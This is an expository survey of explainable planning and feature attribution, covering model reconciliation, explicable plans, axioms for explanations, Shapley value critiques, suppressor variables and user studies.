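Let *C*(π, *M*) be the cost of plan π in model *M*, which is infinite if the plan doesn't work there, and let *C*\*(*M*) be the cost of the cheapest plan. A set of edits that turns *M*<sup>H</sup> into *M*′ explains the robot's plan π if it brings the plan closer to optimal:

*C*(π, *M*′) − *C*\*(*M*′) < *C*(π, *M*<sup>H</sup>) − *C*\*(*M*<sup>H</sup>).

Chakraborti and colleagues then list properties that an explanation should have:

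- It is **complete** if π is optimal in the corrected model, so *C*(π, *M*′) = *C*\*(*M*′).
- It is **concise** if it has few edits.
- It is **monotonic** if it is complete and stays complete whatever remaining differences the person corrects later.

They also want explanations to be easy to compute, which often conflicts with the other aims.

With three differences there are only eight possible sets of corrections. The table lists them for the Fetch robot when every action costs 1.

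| What the person has learned | Cheapest plan in the person's model | Cost | The robot's four-step plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | pick up, move, put down | 3 | works, but costs 1 too much |
| needs tuck | pick up, tuck, move, put down | 4 | optimal |
| needs crouch | pick up, crouch, move, put down | 4 | fails |
| tuck lowers | pick up, move, put down | 3 | works, but costs 1 too much |
| needs tuck, needs crouch | pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | 5 | fails |
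| needs tuck, tuck lowers | pick up, tuck, move, put down | 4 | optimal |
| needs crouch, tuck lowers | pick up, tuck or crouch, move, put down | 4 | optimal |
| all three | pick up, tuck, move, put down | 4 | optimal |

The shortest complete explanation is "moving requires a tucked arm". It addresses every foil, because no plan in the corrected model has a lower cost than the robot's.

But suppose the person later reads in the manual that moving also requires crouching. They still believe that tucking leaves the body up, so the robot's plan now looks impossible to them, and they expect a five-step plan with both actions. The one-edit explanation is therefore not monotonic, because it worked only while the person was mistaken about crouching. If the robot adds that tucking lowers the body, the explanation becomes monotonic, because the only correction left is "needs crouch" and the plan is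 still optimal after it.

Chakraborti and colleagues give the set {needs crouch, tuck lowers}, which is also monotonic. It omits the fact that the arm has to be tucked, so the person will think that crouching would have worked too and may ask why the robot didn't just crouch. If crouching had a lower cost than tucking, the robot's plan would no longer look optimal and this explanation would be incomplete. If the costs are equal, the definition ranks the two monotonic explanations equally.

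Chakraborti and colleagues compare four kinds of explanation:

- A **plan patch** gives every difference that concerns an action in the plan.
- A **model patch** gives every difference between the two models.
- A **minimally complete explanation** is a complete explanation with the fewest edits.
- A **minimally monotonic explanation** is a monotonic explanation with the fewest edits.

For the Fetch robot, the plan patch and the model patch are the same, since all three differences concern tucking or moving. But a plan patch can be incomplete. If the person also believed that the robot could throw the block to location 2, the plan patch would not correct that belief, and the person would still expect a throw. A model patch is always complete and monotonic, but it can be very long. A minimally complete explanation is never longer than a minimally monotonic one, but it is not necessarily part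 of one. For example, "needs tuck" does not appear in {needs crouch, tuck lowers}.

Chakraborti and colleagues note that giving people only part of the truth is common, though it may seem evasive. Doctors tell patients less than they tell colleagues, and schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's.

### Searching through models

To find a minimally complete explanation, a program starts from the person's model and tries single edits, then pairs, and so on, until the robot's plan is optimal in the edited model. The program has to solve a new planning problem for each edited model to check this. To save time, it first tries edits to actions that appear in the robot's plan or in the plan the person expects.

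The search for a minimally monotonic explanation works backward from the robot's model. It removes corrections to find the largest set that the robot can safely leave unsaid, and the corrections that remain are the explanation. If removing some corrections makes the plan no longer optimal, the program can skip every larger set that includes them. For the Fetch robot, it can remove either "needs tuck" or "needs crouch" but not both, and it cannot remove "tuck lowers".

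Chakraborti and colleagues tested both searches by deleting random parts of the action descriptions in standard planning tasks. On four toy-block tasks with ten differences each, the minimally complete explanations had two or three edits, and the program found them in 12 to 127 seconds. The minimally monotonic explanations had three to five edits and took 5 to 18 minutes. In another test, raising the number of differences from three to ten increased the time to find a minimally complete explanation of one plan from 18 seconds to almost two hours.

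A faster version replaces the test for optimality with checks that take less computation. The plan must work, every action in it must supply at least one causal link, and either the plan's cost must have fallen or the person's expected plan must have failed. In two delivery tasks, this version returned three edits, but the shortest complete explanation has five, so its explanations were incomplete.

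### The same problem in logic

The definition so far applies only to optimal plans in classical planning. *A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2022) generalizes it by replacing the two planning models with two knowledge bases, which are sets of logical formulas. The robot's knowledge base KB<sub>*a*</sub> implies some claim φ, and the person's knowledge base KB<sub>*h*</sub> doesn't. An explanation is a set ε of formulas from KB<sub>*a*</sub> such that KB<sub>*h*</sub> implies φ once the person adds ε and drops any old formulas that conflict with it.

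To write a planning task in this form, one fixes a number of steps *n* and introduces a variable for each action and each fact at each time. "Needs tuck" becomes a family of formulas such as "if the robot moves at time 2, its arm is tucked at time 2". The search can treat the whole family as one item. Vasileiou and colleagues then define two claims about a plan with *n* steps:

- The plan is **valid** if the formulas allow at least one course of events in which the robot carries out the plan and the goal holds at time *n*.
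- The plan is **optimal** if it is valid and, in every course of events that the formulas allow, the goal is false at all earlier times.

This version of optimality counts steps instead of adding up action costs, but the two are equal for the Fetch robot when every action costs 1. The Fetch example also shows why a definition of optimality needs both parts. If the person learns only that moving requires crouching, they will rule out the three-step plan they expected, but they will also rule out the robot's plan.

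For hybrid systems, finding an optimal plan is often infeasible, so Vasileiou and colleagues explain only why a plan is valid, not why it is optimal. They also let the designer choose how to measure the length of an explanation, for example by counting all its formulas or only those that are new to the person. This choice matters because their definition, read strictly, requires ε to imply φ on its own, so ε has to include things the person already knows, although their worked example leaves those out.

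*On the Relationship Between KR Approaches for Explainable Planning* (2020) explains why logicians' existing theories of how an agent should revise its beliefs don't quite fit this problem.

Those theories describe one agent that takes in new information and keeps as many of its old beliefs as it can. Model reconciliation involves two knowledge bases, and as the 2020 paper points out, the robot and the person may still disagree about other things afterwards.

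The logical form also lets us say how hard the problem is. Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2021), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, state that deciding whether a claim has a supporting set of at most *k* formulas is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, the same class as finding a short sufficient reason for a neural network's decision. The input size here is the size of the formulas, which grow with the length of the plan.

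The algorithm uses hitting sets, as the theorem about classifiers does. Whenever a proposed explanation fails, the program finds a group of the robot's formulas from which every explanation must include at least one. A smallest set containing at least one formula from each group is a shortest explanation. For the claim that the Fetch robot has no three-step plan, the only group is {needs tuck, needs crouch}.

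### When the planner does not know what the person believes

All of this assumes that the planner has the person's model. Chakraborti and colleagues admitted that a robot would normally have to learn the model, but assumed it was given so they could concentrate on the explanations. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this assumption unrealistic for robots that help people at home, because these people can't be expected to write out everything they believe.

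One reply is that the model of the person can be a rough approximation. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, say that the robot can estimate it from past interactions and that in the worst case it can be empty. An empty model leads to long explanations. Suppose the person knows only the names and costs of the Fetch robot's actions. The shortest complete explanation then has eight statements, one for each end of four causal links: tuck supplies "arm tucked" to move, pick-up supplies "holding block" to put-down, move supplies "robot at 2" to put-down, and put-down supplies "block at 2" to the goal. When the model is empty, model reconciliation therefore gives much the same answer as the older definitions based on causal links.

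Another approach is to find one explanation that works for several possible models, which Sarwar calls a "conformant" explanation. Suppose the robot can't tell whether the onlooker already knows that moving requires crouching. "Needs tuck" alone is enough for someone who doesn't know this, but the plan then looks impossible to someone who does. The set {needs tuck, tuck lowers} works for both. Any monotonic explanation for the most mistaken person also works for everyone who has only some of that person's misconceptions, because knowing more of the truth can't invalidate it. This seems a better reason to prefer monotonic explanations than the chance that someone will read the manual later.

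#### Beliefs with probabilities

In their 2024 paper, Vasileiou and colleagues give each formula in the person's knowledge base a weight. The probability of a possible situation is proportional to *e* raised to the sum of the weights of the formulas that are true in it. An explanation has two parts: formulas ε⁺ that the robot asserts and formulas ε⁻ that it denies. They must satisfy

P(φ | ε⁺) > P(φ) and P(ε⁺ | not ε⁻) > P(ε⁺),

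where P stands for the person's probabilities. The assertions make the explanandum more likely, and the denials make the assertions easier to believe.

One of their examples uses only letters, but it fits the Fetch robot well. The person believes that the floor is level and that on a level floor the robot doesn't need to tuck its arm, each with a weight of 2. The person gives the explanandum, that the robot has to fold its arm, a probability of 0.5. The robot asserts that it needs a tucked arm, and that if it needs one, it has to fold it. Together these assertions raise the probability of the explanandum to 1. However, the person thinks there is only about a 10% chance that both are true, so the robot should also deny the person's belief about level floors. If that belief is false, the chance that both assertions are true rises to 50%.

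This definition shares a weakness with Gärdenfors's, since it requires only that the explanation raise a probability. The robot's second assertion, that it must fold its arm if it needs the arm tucked, raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.55, so it satisfies the first condition by itself. Vasileiou and colleagues rank explanations by a score that combines how much they raise the probability with how plausible they are. This score ranks the two assertions combined well above the second alone, but it doesn't distinguish causes from signs.

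#### Doing without a model of the person

*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) replaces the person's model with a program that predicts people's reactions. Volunteers are shown a few messages about a robot and then one step of its behaviour, and they say whether the step makes sense. The program learns from their answers which messages make which steps understandable, so the robot can explain its behaviour with a set of messages that takes little effort to communicate.

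In their example, a warehouse robot sometimes detours to a docking station, where it recharges and where it also has to take fragile boxes for inspection. A new employee finds the detour puzzling. If the robot says that it recharges there, this won't help an employee who believes that its battery is full. Asking the employee which step looks strange therefore doesn't reveal which belief is wrong. The learned predictor doesn't have to identify the belief, but it works only if the volunteers think about the robot much as the employee does.

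The robot's other option is to ask the person. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) addresses the case where the robot doesn't know the person's model, and the 2026 paper on assistive robots mentions an earlier method in which a robot infers the model through a rule-based dialogue. In a short dialogue of this kind, the Fetch robot could say that moving requires a tucked arm. If the person objects that the robot would still have to crouch, the robot learns which correction to give next.

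*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* uses a language model to predict where the user's model of the task differs from the robot's, based on the user's question and the robot's own data. This method can explain things other than optimality, such as why the robot and the user disagree about where an object is. But without an explicit model of the user, nobody can check that the plan is optimal in that model, so the method can't guarantee that its explanations are complete.

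### Choosing a plan that needs less explaining

A robot can also avoid explaining by doing what people expect. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, call a plan explicable if it works in the robot's model and its cost in the person's model is close to the lowest possible there:

*C*(π, *M*<sup>H</sup>) ≈ *C*\*(*M*<sup>H</sup>).

Such a plan may take the robot more effort. In one of their examples, a robot has to take a photograph in a damaged building, and its commander has an old map. The route that takes the least effort leads through gaps where walls have collapsed, and to justify it the robot has to report three changes to the map. If the robot instead clears some rubble and takes a more familiar route, it only has to report that the passage the commander had in mind is blocked.

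Chakraborti and colleagues let the planner choose the plan and the explanation together. The plan must be optimal in the person's model after the edits *E*, and the planner minimizes

|*E*| + α · (*C*(π, *M*<sup>R</sup>) − *C*\*(*M*<sup>R</sup>)),

which is the number of edits plus α times the extra cost to the robot. When α is 0, the robot picks whichever plan needs the least explaining, however much it costs. When α is large, it picks its own optimal plan and explains it.

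On average across their set of rescue tasks, the robot's optimal plans cost 5.5 and needed 2.5 edits, compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed 1 edit, and fully explicable plans cost 16 and needed none. If these were the options in a single task, their scores would be 2.5, 1 + 3α and 10.5α. The compromise would score lowest, and so be chosen, for α between about 0.13 and 0.5. Below that range the robot would do what the commander expected, and above it the robot would follow its own optimal plan.

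The Fetch robot doesn't have this choice, because the three-step plan the person expects is impossible for it. It has to make at least one correction whatever α is. After the single correction "needs tuck", the robot's optimal plan also looks optimal to the person, so the robot has no reason to choose another.

Explicable behaviour also has a drawback that the formula leaves out. In another of their examples, a Mars rover has received an update that lets it carry several samples at once, but an observer still expects it to empty its store each time. If the rover keeps emptying its store to avoid confusion, the observer's model stays wrong, and the rover faces the same choice on every later task. Correcting the observer's model takes effort once and can help on many later tasks.

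### People who do not plan optimally

Both approaches assume that a plan needs no explanation if it is optimal in the person's model, so model reconciliation returns an empty explanation when that model is the same as the robot's. The assumption would hold for someone who could find an optimal plan as reliably as the planner does, but real people may still need an explanation because of the inferential gap that Sreedharan and colleagues try to close. In a rescue game that Chakraborti and colleagues ran with 27 people, players asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the plan was optimal on their own map.

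In the paper that introduced model reconciliation, Chakraborti and colleagues suggest allowing for this by accepting plans that are nearly optimal, or among the *k* best, in the person's model. The tolerance is hard to set. If the robot accepts any plan within 1 of the lowest cost, the Fetch robot's plan needs no explanation, since its cost is 4 and the person expects 3. But that one extra step is what puzzled the onlooker. A tolerance makes sense only for someone who may not have noticed a slightly better plan.

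### When the planner may be wrong

The definition only allows edits that move the person's model towards the robot's, so it treats the robot's model as correct. Vasileiou and colleagues defend this by arguing that the explanation comes from the robot's perspective, and the robot has to assume its own model is right. That is a good reason to call the explanation sincere, but the explanation could still be false if the robot's model is wrong.

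Suppose again that a typing error makes the Fetch robot beep before every move. Model reconciliation would produce the explanation "moving requires a beep". This is useful to an engineer because it identifies the one statement on which the engineer's model and the robot's differ, and the engineer can then fix it. Chakraborti and colleagues say that the person may either accept the correction to their own model or negotiate, which could lead to a change in the robot's model. But their definition covers only the case where the person accepts the correction.

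Belle (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans*, covers the second. The starting point is an idea from machine learning, where a counterfactual explanation is a similar input that gets a different result. Belle applies this to sequences of actions. If an outcome φ holds after the sequence δ, a counterfactual explanation is a sequence δ′ such that

1. the agent can carry out δ′,
2. φ is false afterwards, and
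3. no other such sequence is closer to δ.

For example, a robot picks up a sturdy object and drops it, and the object doesn't break. The counterfactual explanation is to pick it up, cool it until it becomes brittle, and then drop it.

The result depends on how one measures closeness, and Belle's simplest measure, the difference in length, can favor the wrong counterfactual. In another example, the robot picks up a glass object, drops it and repairs it, so the object ends up whole. Belle's counterfactual is to leave out the repair, which changes the length by one. But picking the object up, cooling it and dropping it also leaves it broken, and that sequence is closer by this measure because it has the same length as the original. Belle also proposes comparing how many kinds of facts the two sequences involve, but comparing the actions themselves would probably better fit the intuition that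 leaving out the repair is the smaller change.

Belle then considers how a user can help an agent whose plan fails because of something it doesn't know. Suppose the agent drops an object without knowing that it is made of glass, and doesn't know that it has broken. The user can suggest a missing action, such as checking whether the object is glass before dropping it, or supply the missing knowledge that it is glass. If the agent has a false belief, the user replaces it with a true one. These are the same kinds of edit as in model reconciliation, except that here the user corrects the agent.

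Belle's definition still assumes that one side is right, because it uses the user's knowledge as a stand-in for the truth. Suppose an engineer's model and a robot's model differ on whether the Fetch robot has to tuck its arm on a level floor. Under the definition by Chakraborti and colleagues, the engineer's model has to change, and under Belle's, the robot's does. To find out which model is right, someone would have to test whether the robot tips over when it drives across a level floor with its arm out.

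## Checking a definition by proof and by cases with known answers

A test drive could show whether the Fetch robot's planning model is right, but a definition of explanation needs a separate check, because a bad definition can pick out useless information even from a perfect model. Researchers can do part of this check without showing anyone an explanation. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) separate the question of what counts as an explanation from the question of which explanations are good for a particular person. They argue that only the second question needs experiments with people, while conceptual analysis and mathematics can address the first.

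### Axioms that cannot all hold

In this literature, an axiom is a condition that any acceptable explanation method should meet. Amgoud and Ben-Naim proposed ten in *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* (2022). These axioms concern explanations of a whole class, such as why a bank's program approves loans in general. An explanation is a set of reasons, and each reason is a set of feature values.

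- **Success**: every question gets at least one reason.
- **Explainability**: no reason is empty.
- **Irreducibility**: no reason contains a value it could do without.
- **Feasibility**: every reason fits at least one member of the class.
- **Representativity**: every member of the class fits at least one reason.
- **Relevance**: reasons contain only values that can make a difference to the class.
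- **Coreness**: reasons contain only values that every member of the class has.
- **Exhaustivity**: every value that can make a difference appears in some reason.
- **Completeness**: every value that all members share appears in some reason.
- **Coherence**: no possible input fits reasons for two different classes.

Coreness and Exhaustivity contradict each other, though each sounds reasonable on its own. For example, the loan program approves anyone with a guarantor, and anyone with a high income and no past default. All refused applicants lack a guarantor and have nothing else in common, so Coreness allows nothing else in a reason for refusal. But Exhaustivity also requires "no high income" and "past default", since either can turn an approval into a refusal.

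Success, Explainability and Coreness cannot all hold either. No feature value is common to all approved applicants, so a reason for approval that contains only shared values must be empty.

The nine axioms other than Coreness are compatible. Only one method satisfies Irreducibility, Feasibility, Representativity and Coherence together, and it gives all the sufficient reasons for a class, so anyone who accepts those four axioms has chosen a definition. Keeping Coreness leads instead to necessary reasons, such as "no guarantor" for refusals.

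Checking for coherence also reveals a fault in methods that use only a sample of inputs. Suppose the sample contains two loan applicants. One had a guarantor, a high income and a clean record, and was approved. The other had only the clean record and was refused. In this sample, "high income" is enough for approval and "no guarantor" is enough for refusal, so an applicant with a high income and no guarantor has a reason for each outcome. Amgoud and Ben-Naim treat LIME and anchors as methods of this kind. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) shows that a sample-based method can be coherent, but only by violating some other axioms.

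Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, apply the same approach to counterfactuals and find five fundamentally different types. One of their proofs uses a method that never gives an explanation but satisfies every axiom on their list except Success, so meeting most of the axioms doesn't show that a method is useful.

### Why a feature's score may not answer the question

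Axioms can also make a method look more reliable than it is. Supporters of SHAP, the tool based on Shapley values, often cite the axioms behind it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examine two of these:

- **Completeness** (not the axiom of that name above): the features' scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a baseline, which is a set of comparison cases or a single one.
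- **Linearity**: if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

SHAP satisfies both, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a path from a reference input to the real one.

Suppose a bank's program gives applicants a rating that depends only on income. An applicant who earns 50,000 is rated 0.6, and the baseline, a reference applicant who earns 20,000, is rated 0.3. The two axioms require the score for income to be 0.3. But the rating might rise steadily with income, or it might peak at 40,000 and be falling at 50,000. The score is 0.3 in both cases, even though a small raise would help the applicant in the first and hurt them in the second.

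The proof generalizes this example. Keep the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and bend the curve further away until the difference from the baseline is any number you like. Every score is then compatible with every kind of local behaviour. The argument needs two assumptions:

1. The feature varies continuously, and the baseline includes cases outside the range that the question is about.
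2. The possible models include ones that behave as required inside that range and are made of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

Suppose someone uses only the score to decide whether the rating falls as income rises. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability of answering "yes" for any model where it does fall, and specificity the lowest probability of answering "no" for any model where it doesn't. The theorem states that

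specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for each, so no rule that uses only the scores has a better guarantee than guessing.

This worst-case result might not apply to most trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether the scores could be used to tell which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, such as taking the model's slope at the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

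Instead, one can state the question first and then answer it by running the model. To find out whether a raise would help an applicant, for example, someone can run the program again with a higher income. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a harder question, whether changing ten features by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. They calculate that if the output never changes faster than the inputs, about 20,000 runs will detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method works only for narrow questions.

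In Freiesleben and König's view, an explanation method correctly describes whatever its formula describes, and the difficulty lies in interpreting the result. They would therefore not call SHAP wrong on this evidence. That is a fair defence of the formula, but people do draw the conclusions that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials in which the researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

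### Scores that put the wrong feature first

Huang and Marques-Silva object to using Shapley values even to explain a single decision. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason for the decision, and they look for cases where an irrelevant feature gets a larger score than a relevant one. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand.

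| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

For the input in the top row, the first feature alone guarantees the output of 1, so the second feature can't change the output while the first stays at 1. The average output over all four rows is 0.75. If the first feature is revealed first, the average rises to 1 and stays there when the second is revealed. If the second feature is revealed first, the average rises to 1.25, and revealing the first then lowers it to 1. The first feature's contributions are +0.25 and −0.25, so its Shapley value is their average, 0. The second feature's contributions are 0 and 0.5, so its value is 0.25.

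Such cases occur in published decision trees as well as in invented tables. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) examined two such trees, one for diagnosing a disease and one for judging whether fruit is ripe. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 19.7% of possible inputs to the first tree and 16.8% to the second. In five other classifiers, this happened for 11.5% to 33.3% of the inputs tested.

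One response is that Shapley values and sufficient reasons measure different things. Huang and Marques-Silva answer that they cannot see what a score of zero would then mean for a feature that settles the decision. They also quote a claim from an early defence of Shapley values, that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" would get zero. However, "no influence" is ambiguous. In the table, the second feature has no influence on this decision but does influence the output when the first feature is 0, and the Shapley axiom guarantees zero only for features that never affect the output. The counterexamples therefore don't contradict the axiom, but they do show that a user who asks why *this* decision came out as it did shouldn't read the scores as a ranking of reasons.

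Another response is to keep Shapley's formula but change the quantity it divides among the features. Létoffé and colleagues give a set of features the value 1 if it guarantees the decision and 0 if it doesn't. In the table, the first feature then scores 1 and the second 0. For the loan applicant who has a guarantor, a high income and a clean record, the scores become 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and no longer depend on how common high incomes are among other applicants. With this change, a feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant.

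*Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, so the repaired score, like any score with this property, is hard to compute in general. For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues check the guarantee only on a sample, which brings back the problem with Coherence. They also compared their tool's top five features with SHAP's on 11 datasets. On an overlap measure from 0 to 1, the average was 0 for handwritten digits and 0.84 for iris flowers. They report "essentially no correlation", which is fair for the digits but not for the irises.

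A ranking can also be unstable when features are strongly correlated, because equally accurate models may rely on different ones. When they do, no ranking of those features can both match every model and stay the same after retraining. Leaving those features unranked avoids the conflict. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) states this result as a theorem and gives a computer-checked proof.

### Data with a known answer

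When a definition specifies a quantity, researchers can also test whether a program finds its true value. In *Statistics and explainability*, Ghidini (2024) proposes doing this with simulated data for which researchers already know that value. Planning researchers can do this easily. If they create an imaginary user's model by deleting statements from a planning model, as Chakraborti and colleagues did, they know every difference between the two models.

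For classifiers, Haufe and colleagues use a tiny problem in which one feature helps only by cancelling noise in another. In a version with simpler numbers, the label *Y* and the second feature *X*₂ are each 1 or −1, chosen independently at random, and the first feature is *X*₁ = *Y* − *X*₂. The four combinations of *Y* and *X*₂ are equally likely.

| Label *Y* | *X*₂ | *X*₁ = *Y* − *X*₂ |
|---|---|---|
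| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 |

*X*₂ alone gives no information about the label, while *X*₁ alone is enough to predict it correctly three quarters of the time, because *X*₁ = 0 occurs with both labels. But *X*₁ + *X*₂ always equals *Y*, so the best classifier adds them. If *X*₁ were the label plus the noise, the best classifier would subtract *X*₂ instead. Statisticians call a feature like *X*₂ a suppressor. In medicine, age could be a suppressor if a disease is linked to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A model would then use age to correct the blood pressure reading.

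Haufe and colleagues propose the statistical association property as a test. A method has this property if it gives a feature a non-zero score only when the feature is statistically associated with the label. Shapley values don't have it. In the top row of the table, the output is 1 and the average output is 0. If the calculation draws the unknown feature independently of the known one, *X*₁ scores 0 and *X*₂ scores 1, even though *X*₂ carries no information about the label. If the draws preserve the correlation between the features, each scores 1/2. Haufe and colleagues list LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations among the other methods that fail. Using a linear model's weights as scores fails too, since both weights here are 1.

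A common test of an explanation's faithfulness would miss this. It removes or scrambles a feature that scored highly and checks whether the model performs worse. Shuffling *X*₂ among the cases lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%, so a method that highlights *X*₂ passes.

Larger benchmarks with known answers have shown similar faults. Haufe and colleagues describe tests with artificial images, brain scans with synthetic lesions, and texts balanced by gender. In one controlled study of images, popular methods tended to highlight the same visually striking features whether they were informative, irrelevant to the label or absent from the training data. Methods designed to reject suppressors did better on non-linear problems. The original such method, Pattern, relates the model's output to each feature separately. In the table above, the output is unrelated to *X*₂, so *X*₂ scores zero.

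One objection is that the classifier does add *X*₂, so a faithful account of it has to say so. A developer who deleted *X*₂ as unimportant and retrained the classifier on *X*₁ alone would lose a quarter of the accuracy. Haufe and colleagues reply that faithfulness to the model isn't enough for people's usual purposes. A doctor who sees age highlighted may take it for a risk factor. An auditor who finds that a hiring model gives weight to sex can't tell whether the model exploits that information or removes its influence from another feature.

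Both sides are right, because they are explaining different things. *X*₂ is part of the answer when the developer asks what the program computes, but not when the doctor asks which features are informative about the disease. Haufe and colleagues themselves say that no single explanation can serve every purpose, so it would be a mistake to demand the association property of all explanations. It is a fair requirement for any method whose users conclude that a highlighted feature is linked to the label, but it is only a minimum, because a feature can be associated with a disease without causing it.

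### A test for a whole model

A feature score covers one aspect of a model. Merry and colleagues ask for an account of all of it, and their criterion from December 2025 tests whether a model is inherently explainable. They draw the model as a graph in which each node is an input, a calculation or an output. An explanation then needs:

1. **Annotations of the parts.** Each one identifies a part of the graph, states a hypothesis about what it does and gives evidence. The evidence can be a derivation or an experiment, such as removing the part, but the intended audience must accept that kind of evidence.
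2. **Annotations of the combinations.** Knowing that one part computes a risk from age and another a risk from blood pressure doesn't reveal whether the model adds or multiplies them.
3. **Full coverage.** Every node and every combination needs a valid annotation, up to one that covers the whole model from inputs to output.

Feature scores alone don't qualify, because they make no claim about how the model behaves, though they can serve as evidence for one.

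Small linear regressions and decision trees meet the definition of explainability, as does PREDICT, the model of heart disease risk that doctors in New Zealand use. Merry and colleagues annotated its 12 predictors, combined them into four groups and added one annotation for the whole model. For age, for instance, they wrote that each extra year raises the risk by about 7–8%, and cited the model's coefficient as evidence. They wrote the annotations for academics with experience of predictive models, so the result doesn't show that PREDICT is explainable to patients.

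Even the regression with 10,000 terms formally meets the definition, since one can annotate each term and add that "all 10,000 features combine additively". That would help the audience only if the terms fell into meaningful groups. The same concern should apply to a decision tree with 10,000 branches, where "exactly one branch applies to each input" is true but no more helpful.

According to Merry and colleagues, dense neural networks fail the criterion because nothing in their structure indicates where one part ends and another begins. Even a network with 37 nodes and 336 connections has about 10¹⁰¹ possible sets of connections. Trying them all is infeasible, but a good division might still be found another way. Gross and colleagues, for example, explained their small transformers without searching every subset. Merry and colleagues present the criterion as sufficient but not necessary,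 so a model that fails it may still be explainable.

The criterion also doesn't test whether a model matches the world. A classifier that uses a suppressor can pass with the annotation "*X*₂ adds 1 for each unit", which is true of the classifier but could still mislead a doctor.

### The order of the checks

Haufe and colleagues recommend first identifying what users need to know and stating it as a formal problem, then designing a method, analysing it mathematically and testing it on data with known answers. This order saves work because experiments cannot fix a definition that contradicts itself.

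| Check | What a failure means |
|---|---|
| Can all the axioms hold together? | No method can satisfy them, so someone has to give one up. |
| Can two models get the same explanation but differ on the question? | The explanation can't settle the question, however accurately a program computes it. |
| Does the program find the right answer when researchers know it? | Either the definition or the program is unsuitable for data of this kind. |
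| Do verified annotations cover the whole model? | Nobody has yet shown that the model is inherently explainable. |

After a failure in the third row, an exact calculation on a small case can show whether the definition or the program is at fault. In the suppressor example, the exact Shapley values give credit to *X*₂, so a better approximation wouldn't help and the definition has to change. If the exact values had been right and the program's output wrong, the program would need fixing. Passing the third check is weaker evidence than failing it, since simulated data can't reproduce everything in a real hospital or bank.

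## Checking a definition against what people do and understand

A proof can show that an explanation meets a definition, but researchers need experiments with people to find out whether the explanation helps them understand the plan better. Some experiments test whether the explanations people give for plans fit the definition, and others test whether people understand more when they receive an explanation that meets it.

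### How people explain a plan to a colleague

Chakraborti and colleagues did both for model reconciliation, in which a robot corrects a person's model of the task until the robot's plan looks optimal. In their first study, the participants played the robot. Each saw a map of a damaged building with a route on it, next to a colleague's map that showed some of the rubble in the wrong places. The participants had to mark corrections on the colleague's map to convince the colleague that the route worked and was the best one. Each person explained 12 routes. Twelve people got only these instructions, and ten others also had to use as little information as they could.

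The first group mostly marked every difference between the maps, whether or not it mattered for the route. The second group mostly gave minimally complete explanations, the smallest sets of corrections that make the route optimal. Chakraborti and colleagues had expected people to leave out irrelevant details without being asked, and they report that this hypothesis failed. They suggest that people marked everything because there were few differences and no time limit.

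The second group's behaviour gives the definition only limited support. They were told to make the route optimal on the colleague's map with as little information as possible, which is almost the definition of a minimally complete explanation. The result shows that people can produce such explanations on a small map, but not that they would choose to. The researchers had also shown everyone how to annotate a map, so it is unsurprising that most explanations were map corrections. Most participants agreed that these corrections were necessary, but fewer thought they were sufficient, and many added written comments.

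A few explanations fitted none of the formal types:

- Some people left out corrections that the colleague could work out by watching. If the robot has already driven down a corridor, the colleague knows that it wasn't blocked.
- Some guessed which other routes the colleague had in mind and explained why those were worse.
- Some compared the costs of the routes.

### Judging the robot's routes

In the second study, 27 people played the robot's commander. For each of the same 12 maps, the robot proposed a route, and the player decided whether it was the best possible or merely workable. Players gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. They could pass without penalty. For the robot's own optimal routes, the program randomly gave a minimally complete explanation, a list of every difference, or a plan patch, which here covered only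 what the player needed to see that the route worked.

Players who asked for an explanation usually judged the route correctly, whichever type of explanation they got. The plan patches are the most informative case because, on four or five of the maps (the paper gives both numbers), the patch proved only that the route worked. The right answer on those maps was that the route might not be the best. Most players gave that answer, so they could tell a complete explanation from an incomplete one.

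However, this result covers only players who asked for an explanation. According to the theory, players need one when the robot's route is not the best on their own map, but in those cases they didn't ask about 40% of the time. Asking improves a player's expected score if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than about 7 percentage points, so the players who didn't ask had probably not noticed that their map showed a better route.

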